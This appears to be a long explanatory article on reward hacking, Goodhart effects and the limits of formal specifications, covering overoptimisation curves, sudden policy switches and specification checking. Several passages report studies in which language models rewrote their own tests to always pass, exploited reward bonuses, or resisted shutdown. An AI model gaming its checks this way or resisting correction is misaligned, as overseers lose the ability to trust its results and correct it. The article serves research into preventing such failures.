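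Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the average, but Llama was extremely unlikely to produce it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 points and diverge from Llama by 13 nats. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only outputs that rank in the top 1 in 600,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs.

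These measurements suggest, but don't establish, that the errors were light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues measured the total reward, in which heavy-tailed errors could in principle cancel against heavy-tailed true values, though they consider this unusual. Their search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Results from two small reward models are also weak evidence about the much larger proxies now in use.

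### The measured curves

The classic measurements of true value under optimisation are those of Gao and colleagues, who used GPT-3 models. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised language models against those proxies and tracked the larger model's score, R, as the true value. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting R to zero for the base policy, they fitted these curves:

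- Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Roughly, α measures the initial benefit of optimisation and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors counteract it. Under best-of-n, true value peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to the base level at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula for true value cannot be right very close to the base policy, where its slope is infinite.

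Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions for values up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so true value declined more slowly. More training data for the proxy also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true value peaked at almost the same divergence.

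A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the true score. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The paper also estimates the benefit of training a new reward model at intervals. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and α and β stay the same, the final true score rises by βd log k. This gain was calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured in an experiment, but it suggests that further optimisation can keep helping when people keep replacing the reward model.

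Independent, light-tailed errors would not explain the decline in these curves. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the errors depend on true value, though they can't exclude heavy tails in OpenAI's reward models. Gao and colleagues describe one way this dependence could arise. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation will then lengthen answers beyond the point where length helps. Their experiments leave out another source of error, which is that the preferences people express may not match what they want.

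Later work by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describes four ways true value can change as optimisation increases under best-of-n and similar methods: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the beginning.

Wahi illustrates two of these shapes with five possible outputs. When the proxy overrates two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n raises average true value from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless, true value falls from the start. If the proxy adds the same constant to every output's true value, the error does no harm because the ranking of outputs stays the same.

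Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true value can have at most one turning point for any bounded, non-negative true reward. This is too general. Suppose that outputs are worth 1 if their proxy score falls between the 65th and 75th percentiles, or in a band a tenth of a percentile wide around the 99th, and 0 otherwise. Average true value under best-of-n rises to 0.15 at n = 3, falls to about 0.02 at n = 20, recovers to 0.04 at n = 100 and then falls again. A developer who sees true value decline therefore cannot rule out a recovery, or be sure that a recovery will last.

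When true reward has a single peak, Khalaf and colleagues can find it from a sample of outputs that have both proxy and true scores. In one experiment, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses. Selection tuned to the peak earned about 10 per cent more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. The method needs some measurements of true value, or of a trusted substitute such as a more expensive reward model.

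### The case for a limit on optimisation

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) concludes that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation, which developers could impose by stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity. The paper argues that a trained system cannot satisfy its written objective exactly, because models, data and computing time are finite, and that no written objective fully captures what developers want. It then argues that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a plausible default, that nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimisation starts to do harm, and that a capable agent pushed beyond that point would resist correction until people irreversibly lost control.

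The two gaps are real, but they are not enough on their own to support the conclusion. Maximising a proxy with a constant error does no harm, and maximising one with a small uniform error bound can lose only a little, even though both proxies have a gap.

The claim about a plausible default is weaker than it looks. Maier and colleagues write that avoiding the strong form requires the error to have a thinner tail than the true goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential example contradicts this, because the goal is bounded and so the error has the thicker tail, yet true value only levels off. Maier and colleagues also argue that errors can grow in any of the many directions a proxy leaves unconstrained. That is a good reason to worry about general-purpose systems, but it doesn't show how large the errors are or how they relate to true value.

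Locating the turning point depends on being able to measure true value. Khalaf and colleagues found it from samples, and Gao and colleagues predicted true scores well beyond their original data, but both used a reward model as a stand-in for true value. Maier and colleagues' position is stronger when nobody can measure the goal reliably, but a limit is then hard to choose, because a safety margin is of little use without some estimate of where the danger begins.

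The most important premise is that harm could be irreversible. If developers could notice when true value began to fall, they could stop optimising and restore an earlier version. They need a limit in advance only if serious harm could occur before they notice it, or if they could not undo it. Maier and colleagues base this premise on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would all benefit from continuing to operate and gaining resources. They also cite controlled experiments in which models tried to avoid shutdown, and acknowledge that some philosophers dispute whether instrumental convergence is inevitable. Someone who accepts the premise has a strong reason to limit optimisation even if the strong form of Goodhart's law is unlikely, because a small chance of permanently losing control could outweigh a large gain in performance.

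## Sudden changes in behaviour

An optimiser can reverse its choice between two options when their scores change very slightly. Suppose that option A is truly worth 1 and option B is worth 0, and the proxy rates B above A by δ, which may be negative. A Boltzmann optimiser that starts with the two equally likely chooses B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−kδ)),

where k is the optimisation pressure.

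| Pressure k | Probability of B when δ = −0.01 | Probability of B when δ = +0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 100 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

This small revision of the proxy hardly changes the expected true value at a pressure of 10, but at 1,000 it lowers it from almost 1 to almost 0. The change is continuous at any finite pressure, but it happens over a narrower range of δ as the pressure rises. Raising the probability of B from 10 to 90 per cent takes an increase in δ of 0.44 at a pressure of 10, but only 0.0044 at 1,000.

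The loss is large only because the proxy's score for B is far too high, so the example is consistent with the 2ε bound. If the proxy correctly scores A at 1, it scores the worthless B at 0.99 before the revision and 1.01 afterwards. The error did no harm while A scored slightly higher, and anyone who judged the proxy by the optimiser's choices would have thought it excellent. If B were truly worth 0.99, the choice would flip just as suddenly, but the loss would be only 0.01.

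Behaviour can also change quickly when the proxy stays the same and only the optimisation pressure rises. At the railway junction with 20 switches, the odds of a crash start at about one in a million and are multiplied by e^(0.1k) at pressure k. The probability of a crash stays below 1 per cent until the pressure reaches about 92, then rises to 99 per cent by about 184.

### Why the best policy jumps

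Karwowski and colleagues extend the two-option case geometrically to whole decision problems. They describe each policy by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less according to the discount factor. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. The lists for all possible policies form a polytope, a flat-faced solid that can have more than three dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies that never act at random. Because return is a weighted sum of the frequencies, at least one corner always achieves the maximum.

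For the toy boat race with γ = 0.9, the polytope is a triangle. At one corner the boat races to the finish, at another it turns off and circles forever, and at the third it shuttles between the track and the lagoon. Racing has a proxy return of 10 points. If circling gave c points a step instead of 3, its proxy return would be 9c. At c = 1.10 this is 9.9, so the best policy under the proxy finishes the race. At c = 1.12 it is 10.08, so the best policy under the proxy never finishes, and the true return drops from 1 to 0.

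A gradual change in the agent can have the same effect. With the original 3 points a step, an agent that slowly became more patient would switch from racing to circling when γ passed 10/13, or about 0.77.

Most small changes to an objective do not change the best policy. The best policy changes only when the objective turns past a right angle to one of the polytope's edges. At the right angle itself, all policies along that edge are equally good. Karwowski and colleagues plot training runs for a problem with two states and two actions, and the endpoint jumps from one corner to another once the angle between the proxy and the true reward passes a critical value.

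Optimising a fixed proxy harder produces a milder change. Karwowski and colleagues consider training that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. Inside the polytope this direction is constant, and true reward rises as long as the angle between the true and proxy rewards is less than 90 degrees. When training reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that face, and true reward may then start to fall. True reward does not jump at the turn, but its trend before the turn does not predict its trend afterwards. Later turns are more likely to be harmful, because the angle between the direction of training and the proxy's direction keeps growing.

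Karwowski and colleagues generated many small problems, including grids, trees and random networks of states, to see how often true reward falls. For each problem, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. True reward ended below its peak in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points. Proxies further from the true reward caused larger drops and earlier peaks. The number of states made no significant difference.

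The 19.3 per cent includes drops of any size. Their sizes were roughly exponentially distributed, so small drops were much more common than large ones. The experiment shows that a decline is common when rewards are random, but it doesn't measure how sudden the decline is. A designer's proxy may also differ from the true objective in less random ways.

### Thresholds in capability

Researchers had often seen reward hacking but had rarely studied it systematically. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for the point at which it begins. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

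| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Did true reward fall in larger models? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Covid-19 policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
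| Covid-19 policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars joining a highway from a ramp. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, slightly slowing the traffic behind them. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. If 20 cars are on the highway, one is on the ramp, and merging slows everyone to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the ramp car stays put, it never completes its commute, but with the others travelling at 25, the average is 23.8.

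Some other cases are less clearly failures. In the Covid-19 task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because early restrictions are unpopular. In the insulin task, the larger network reduced the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which counted against it because the true objective was the patient's expected cost. A designer who cared most about health would have preferred the larger network in both tasks.

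The experiments also varied measures of capability other than network size. In the Atari game, increasing model size did no harm, but once the agent had trained past a certain point, its true reward fell because the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement. In a traffic task, giving the agent finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. A proxy may therefore look safe as one kind of capability increases but fail when a different kind increases.

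Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs of each policy they checked. The correlation was usually strongly positive, even for agents that hacked the proxy. It was negative only in the task that replaced commuting time with speed, so checking the correlation would have missed most of the failures.

### When hacking comes back

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed a switch of this kind while training two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models were trained on medium and hard programming problems and earned 0.5 points for code that compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. Wu and Tang also let the models rewrite the function that ran the tests, but never prompted them to do so.

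Both models went through the same three phases across five random seeds. For roughly the first ten training steps, the models rewrote the tests in many attempts, but most of these attempts failed because the models' own solutions could not pass the new tests. From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and seldom succeeded. They then went back to rewriting the tests, but now replaced the checks with print statements that always passed, which soon became their main strategy.

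The two-option case helps explain the return. Let A be an honest attempt and B an attempt to rewrite the tests. Ignoring the points for compiling, δ is 3 times the difference between their success rates. Early on, both success rates were low, so neither had much of an advantage. Once a model has found a rewrite that always passes, δ is close to 3 on any problem it can't solve honestly.

If this is right, making honest reward more plentiful should delay or prevent the return to hacking. Wu and Tang tested this by switching to easy and medium problems. Phi kept solving them honestly, but Llama, which solved fewer, went back to hacking. They also capped the number of correct answers that could contribute to each training step, at limits from 50 down to 10. The lower the cap, the sooner hacking returned in both models. This is good evidence about the cause because the experiment directly changed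 the supply of honest reward. However, it involved only two small models, and Wu and Tang acknowledge that developers would not normally give a model write access to its own tests.

How soon behaviour changes also depends on the kind of model. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes an experiment that added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the reward of any answer containing the word "absolutely". Over 100 training steps, models that reason before answering began to exploit the bonus sooner than models that answer directly. Both kinds ended up using the word in almost every answer.

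Wu and Tang cite work indicating that gaming a score can escalate into broader misalignment, including deceptive behaviour that persists after training. One example is *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. A sudden rise in hacking on programming tasks could therefore come with other changes in behaviour that programming tests would not reveal.

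### Are the jumps artefacts of measurement?

A similar question arose earlier about the abilities of language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

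Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the model's expected score is p¹⁰. As p rises through 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the average number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 5 to 1, but the expected score rises from 0.001 to 0.006, 0.03, 0.11 and 0.35. On a test of 100 questions, each of the two weakest models would probably score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Testing too few large models can make the rise look even sharper.

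Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under just two metrics. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model's top choice was correct. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict metric but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

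*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that some sudden jumps in performance remain under continuous metrics. For example, training runs that differ only in their random seed can fall into two separate groups.

In the two-option case, the logarithm of the odds of B is kδ, which changes linearly with either k or δ. On that scale the change is gradual and easy to predict. It is just as harmful, though, because the designers care about true value, which still falls from almost 1 to almost 0. For an optimiser that always picks the best policy, as in the boat race, the jump is not an artefact of the scale, because true return is a weighted sum of frequencies.

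Pan and colleagues measured graded quantities such as commuting time, so an all-or-nothing metric can't explain the sudden shifts they reported, but sparse data might. They marked the shifts on plots without describing a statistical test, and a dataset they later built from the traffic and Covid-19 tasks contains only 10 to 23 policies per proxy. With so few policies, a steep but continuous decline could look like a jump. The highway merge is the most convincing case of a real jump, because stopping on the ramp is a different strategy from merging slightly worse.

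Wu and Tang's reward is the kind of metric that Schaeffer and colleagues warn about, since a program that passes nine tests out of ten earns no more than one that passes none. But the reward is also the training signal, and training can't reinforce near misses that earn nothing, so the strict scoring helps to cause the return to hacking. A change of scale also couldn't turn a steady rise into a fall followed by a rise. The break may still be less sharp than it looks, because the count of rewritten tests combines two strategies that may each have changed smoothly, one fading as the other spread.

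### Extrapolating from weaker systems

Developers often test a smaller or less heavily trained system to predict how a stronger one will behave. At the junction with 20 switches, the crash happens about once in 10,000 runs at a pressure of 46, so a thousand tests would probably find none. With enough tests, a developer could measure that rate and the 1 per cent rate at a pressure of 92. A straight line through the two rates predicts about 3 per cent at a pressure of 184, but the correct figure is 99 per cent, which the developer would get by extending a straight line through the logarithms of the odds instead.

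In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) show that a more elaborate version of this can work for real models. They collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Their simulator tracks how likely the model is to solve, hack or otherwise fail each problem. After each simulated training step, it adjusts the log-odds of these outcomes, including on problems the model did not attempt in that step.

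The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict the onset of hacking in a model with 4 billion. Across eight training set-ups that were not used to fit the simulator, the typical error in the predicted median onset was 11.3 per cent. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up had an error of 23.5 per cent, presumably because onset varied so much between repeated runs. The simulator's ranking of the set-ups by risk was also more accurate than the ranking based on five runs of each.

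A higher rate of hacking before training did not reliably mean an earlier onset. More attempts per problem could make hacking start earlier, probably because they gave the model more chances to discover a rare hack. Starting with easy problems also led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. This fits Wu and Tang's finding about scarce honest reward. Four better orderings chosen with the simulator delayed onset in real training by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four standard ones.

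These predictions relied on favourable conditions. The larger model trained on the same pool of problems with the same loopholes, the researchers already had a way to detect the hacks, and they could sample the larger model's behaviour before training. The smaller model had also learned to hack, which gave them a rate to extrapolate from. They would have no such rate for a strategy that only the stronger system can find or carry out.

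Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. They also tried to detect problematic policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted one, usually from a smaller network. Guessing would rank a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one half the time. Each of the three detectors they report did so less than 60 per cent of the time on at least one of five problems.

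## What can be written as a formal specification

A formal specification can rule out a bad strategy before anyone has seen a system use it, but only if its author can describe, in a language that a verifier accepts, what makes the strategy bad. The table gives an example of each main form of specification.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | Given a sorted list and a number k, the program returns the first position of k, or −1 if k is missing |
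| Input–output bound | If the obstacle is less than 10 metres away, the network's braking output is at least 0.8 |
| Temporal logic: safety | The boat never catches fire |
| Temporal logic: liveness | The boat eventually finishes |
| Reward function | 1 for finishing and 0 for everything else |
| Probabilistic limit | The probability of a fire during a race is below 0.001 |

A *precondition* describes the inputs that a program must handle, and a *postcondition* describes the acceptable outputs for each. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the search task to show how either can go wrong. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, counting from 0. If the postcondition only requires a 20 at the returned position, it also accepts position 3. If the precondition requires each number to be larger than the one before, a program can pass verification and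 still fail on this list.

An input–output bound specifies, usually with inequalities, which outputs a neural network may give for a range of inputs. It works well when the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. Nobody can write inequalities that pick out every picture of a pedestrian, so for images engineers often settle for a narrower requirement, for example that small changes to a particular picture must not change the network's answer.

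*Temporal logic* describes how a system behaves over time. The best-known version, linear temporal logic, has operators such as G for "always", F for "eventually" and X for "at the next step". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) gives examples from standard control problems. The requirement that a pole stay balanced is written G up, the requirement that a car reach its goal is F goal, and the requirement that a pendulum swing up and then stay there is F G up. The car's formula is a *liveness property*, which requires something good to happen eventually. No finite run can violate it, because the car may still arrive later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because a run that misses the deadline violates it.

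A reward function ranks behaviours without dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A designer can add a threshold, such as an expected return of at least 0.8, which gives a requirement that a system can fully meet. A probabilistic limit, such as a maximum probability of fire, applies to a system's behaviour over many possible runs, so one fire doesn't prove a violation. The limit also needs a time period, because a small risk of fire in each race adds up over many races.

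### The sorted list with nothing in it

Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, discuss a program that should sort a list. Suppose that its specification only requires the output to be in order:

for all positions i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j].

A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two positions to compare. A sound verifier can correctly certify the program.

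The missing condition is that the output must have the same elements as the input, with every value occurring exactly as many times in both. If the condition only requires that every value in one list also appears in the other, the program can drop repeated values. For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, the conditions give these results.

| Output | In order? | Same values? | Same number of each value? |
|---|---|---|---|
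| Empty list | Yes | No | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 2, 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1, 1, 2, 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Together, the ordering and counting requirements allow exactly one output for any list of numbers. They would allow more than one for customer records sorted by surname, since two customers called Smith could appear in either order, and the designer would have to decide whether that matters. The repaired specification also does not limit how long the program may take.

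Experts can overlook wrong outputs that a specification allows. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes a specification, written by GPT-4, for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every value in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", although an empty list always satisfies it. Replacing "if a value is in the result, it is in both lists" with "a value is in the result if and only if it is in both lists" fixes this.

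Amster and colleagues used 182 program specifications that did not match their written requirements, and the verifier accepted the accompanying program in every case. A successful proof therefore cannot be used to detect such mismatches. These examples were chosen to pass verification, so the result doesn't show how common such mismatches are. People who write specifications in good faith introduce them by accident, and a system trained to satisfy a verifier may learn to exploit them.

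### Specifications that hold because nothing triggers them

A specification of the form "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If A can never happen, the specification is *vacuous*, and every program satisfies it. Suppose one engineer adds the precondition that a room's temperature is at least 50, thinking in Fahrenheit, and another adds that it is at most 20, thinking in Celsius. No number meets both conditions, so the verifier will certify any heating controller.

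The world model can also be the cause. "Whenever the boat catches fire, it returns to harbour" is a sensible requirement, but a verifier will find no violation if the model of the boat leaves out fires. An engineer can test for this by replacing the conclusion with an impossible one. If the verifier can still prove "whenever the boat catches fire, 0 equals 1", the model contains no fires.

*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar problem in specifications written by language models. The researchers asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to describe 100 systems in TLA+, a specification language for concurrent and distributed systems. Each answer had to define the system's behaviour and the properties to check. A program called a model checker then explored every state the described system could reach.

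Of the 300 answers, 30 passed. In nine of these, the system never left its initial state, so it had no behaviour to check. Another nine checked only that variables held the right type of data. That left 12 meaningful passes, or 4 per cent of the answers instead of 10 per cent.

A further test by Bisharat and colleagues reduced the figure to 1.7 per cent, but this result is hard to interpret. They replaced each safety property with "true" and counted a pass as meaningful only if the new run failed. A system that satisfies a real property should normally also satisfy "true", however useful the original property was. A more informative test would introduce a fault into the system's behaviour and check whether the original property then fails.

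### Tasks that no reward can express

Rewards in reinforcement learning are usually *Markov*, meaning they depend on the current state and action (and perhaps the next state) but not on earlier history. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that there are tasks no such reward can express.

One of their examples works like this. A robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does, and in each room it can sweep or dust. The designer will accept either policy that sweeps one room and dusts the other. Let S₁ be the total discounted reward for always sweeping the first room, D₂ the total for always dusting the second, and so on. Then

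(S₁ + D₂) + (D₁ + S₂) = (S₁ + S₂) + (D₁ + D₂).

The left side is the sum of the returns of the two acceptable policies, and the right side is the sum for the two unacceptable ones. If a reward gave both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger. The two sides are always equal, so no such reward exists.

The obstacle disappears if the state also records what the robot did in the previous room, because the reward can then favour doing something different. Abel and colleagues' theorem takes the states as given and assumes a finite environment, deterministic policies and a fixed discount factor. It compares policies by their return from the starting state. Under these assumptions, Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. When they applied it to random tasks in small environments,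 nearly every setting they tried had some tasks that no reward could express.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a more demanding definition of a task. They ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, since training rarely finds the best one. They identify three kinds of task that usually fail this test:

- **Combining several objectives.** A single reward can express a weighted sum of objectives, but not "maximise speed among policies that are at least 90 per cent reliable", except in trivial cases.
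- **Avoiding risk.** Someone might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. If γ is at least 0.5, any new reward that keeps the original order of all conceivable histories can only rescale the returns or shift them by a constant, so it cannot add this caution.
- **Keeping options open.** "Always be able to return to the start" depends on what the robot could do, even if it never does it. A designer who knows the environment can write a suitable reward for it, but no single reward works in every environment.

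These results still leave designers with options. Skalse and Abate also show that a designer who only wants one particular policy to be optimal can use a Markov reward, provided the policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state. The result about risk covers histories that are impossible in the actual environment, and a designer who knows the environment can sometimes avoid the restriction. Researchers also have algorithms for handling all three kinds of task without reducing them to a single reward.

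### Goals that an agent cannot reliably learn

Temporal logic can express some goals that rewards can't, but that doesn't ensure an agent can learn to achieve them. Yang and colleagues study an agent that learns about an unknown environment by trying actions. They ask for a *probably approximately correct* guarantee, which means that after a limited number of trials, the agent should, with probability at least 1 − δ, have a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of trials may depend on the size of the environment and the precision demanded, but not on unknown details of how the environment behaves.

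They prove that this is possible only for formulas that can always be decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "the light is on for the next two steps". This excludes "eventually reach the goal" and "never fall into the trap".

The proof uses a pair of environments that look the same at first. In each, one action leads to the goal with a small probability p and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise, the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Until the agent sees one of these rare events, it can only guess, and after N trials it has still seen nothing with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. A failure probability of at most δ therefore takes at least

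N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. With δ = 0.1, that means about 1,600 trials if p is 0.001 and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, no number of trials is certain to be enough.

Discounted rewards avoid this problem because they give little weight to the distant future. If reaching the goal earns 1 point, p is one in a million and γ is 0.99, the right action has a return of only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the return. Under the formula "eventually reach the goal", by contrast, the right action succeeds with certainty and the wrong one always fails.

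The theorem concerns learning in an unknown environment. An engineer with an accurate world model can calculate the probability that a policy satisfies the formula. Yang and colleagues point out that either knowing a minimum value for the transition probabilities or adding a deadline also restores the guarantee. Other methods train on a relaxed formula that matches the original only in a limit that training can't reach. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these relaxed formulas as proxies for the true ones, so a designer who starts with an exact specification can still end up optimising a proxy.

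### Writing down harm

"Do no harm" is an attractive safety specification, but philosophers disagree about what harm is. In a well-known case, a man buys golf clubs as a present for a friend, then keeps them. Some people think he has harmed his friend, and others think he has only failed to benefit him.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens et al., 2022) defines harm by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a default action. If the person would have been better off under the default, the difference is the harm. Suppose someone keeps golf clubs that were meant as a present for a friend, whose well-being is 1 with the clubs and 0 without them. Keeping the clubs causes a harm of 1 if the default is to hand them over, and no harm if the default is to give nothing.

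Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, propose a rival definition. As Richens and colleagues describe it, in simple cases an action is harmful if it leaves someone below a default level of well-being and another action would have left them better off. If the default is 0.5, perhaps because the friend was expecting the golf clubs, then not giving them to him harms him. If the default is 0, the normal level for someone without new golf clubs, it doesn't. Both definitions can therefore give either answer, and people who disagree about the case can argue about which default to use.

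The definitions differ more when several causes are involved. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase just before a second robot would have done so. The vase would have broken anyway, so there is no harm when the outcome is compared with the first robot doing nothing. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use a definition of causation that allows other facts to be held as they actually were. The second robot never touched the vase, and if that fact is held fixed, the vase would have survived without the first robot, so the first robot caused the breakage. Richens and colleagues object that defining harm by causation in this way is too permissive, because an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful.

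A verifier could apply either definition once a designer had supplied the defaults and a causal model. Whether an AI system that withholds useful medical advice violates the specification would depend on which default the designer chose.

### Why constraints can leave the problem in place

Designers might let the system maximise a proxy and verify that it never breaks certain rules, instead of writing down everything they want. Skalse and Abate's result on combining objectives implies that this can express requirements that a single reward cannot. But the system will still choose the option that scores best on the proxy among those the rules allow.

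In the toy boat race with γ = 0.9, racing returns 10 points and circling in the lagoon returns 27. Suppose the designers prove that the boat never enters the lagoon. If the course also has a cove where the boat can earn 2 points a step, circling there returns 18 points, so the boat goes to the cove. If they exclude that too, a third spot worth 1.2 points a step returns 10.8, which still beats racing. The proof about the lagoon is correct in every case, but racing becomes the best choice only when the rules exclude every bad policy that scores more than 10.

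Excluding most of the bad options may achieve nothing. If the rules exclude 999 of the 1,000 bad states but the proxy gives the remaining one the highest score of any permitted state, a strong enough optimiser will still choose it.

Probabilistic limits have a similar weakness. If the specification allows the boat to enter the lagoon with a probability of at most 1 per cent, the policy with the highest score enters with a probability of exactly 1 per cent, because this raises its expected return from 10 to 10.17.

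Constraints give better protection when they limit the damage instead of listing known exploits. If every permitted option has a true value of at least 0.8, the result is at least that good however badly the proxy ranks the options. To prove this, though, the designers have to put that minimum true value into the specification, so they again face the difficulty of writing down what they want.

### Checking a specification against intent

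Lahiri points out that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is correct, since the intent exists only in the user's head. Other methods can still find many mistakes before the user has to review the specification.

The simplest way to check a specification is to try it on examples. It should accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones, and both can be checked before anyone writes the program. Researchers often call these two qualities soundness and completeness, but Agarwal and colleagues use the two terms in the opposite way to Lahiri. It is clearer to call a specification *too strong* if it rejects correct behaviour and *too weak* if it accepts incorrect behaviour.

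*Mutation* produces the incorrect examples by altering correct ones. For sorting, one could delete a number from the correct output 1, 1, 2, 3. The specification that only requires order still accepts the result, which exposes the gap. The choice of mutations matters. Swapping two unequal numbers always breaks the order, so someone who tried only swaps would conclude that the faulty specification was perfect. Lahiri reports that automated checks of this kind found the gap in the common-elements specification, along with several other errors that human reviewers had missed.

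Examples can also reveal what the user means. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, "remove duplicates" could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. The tool TiCoder looks for inputs on which candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers and benchmark problems, it raised the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent.

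Another method is to have someone restate the specification without seeing the original requirement. Amster and colleagues do this with two language models. One translates the formal specification into plain English, and the other compares the translation with the requirement. The translator never sees the requirement because a model that has already read "sort a list" may describe an incomplete specification as if it fully specified sorting.

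The test set contained 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements. About a third were reworded without changing the meaning, so that a model couldn't succeed just by spotting edits. The score is the average of the share of matching pairs accepted and the share of mismatched pairs rejected. Across four formal languages, the two-step method scored 87.9 to 93.1 per cent. A single model that saw both texts scored 79.6 to 84.0 per cent, or 83.0 to 88.9 per cent when it also had a list of harmless rewordings and common errors.

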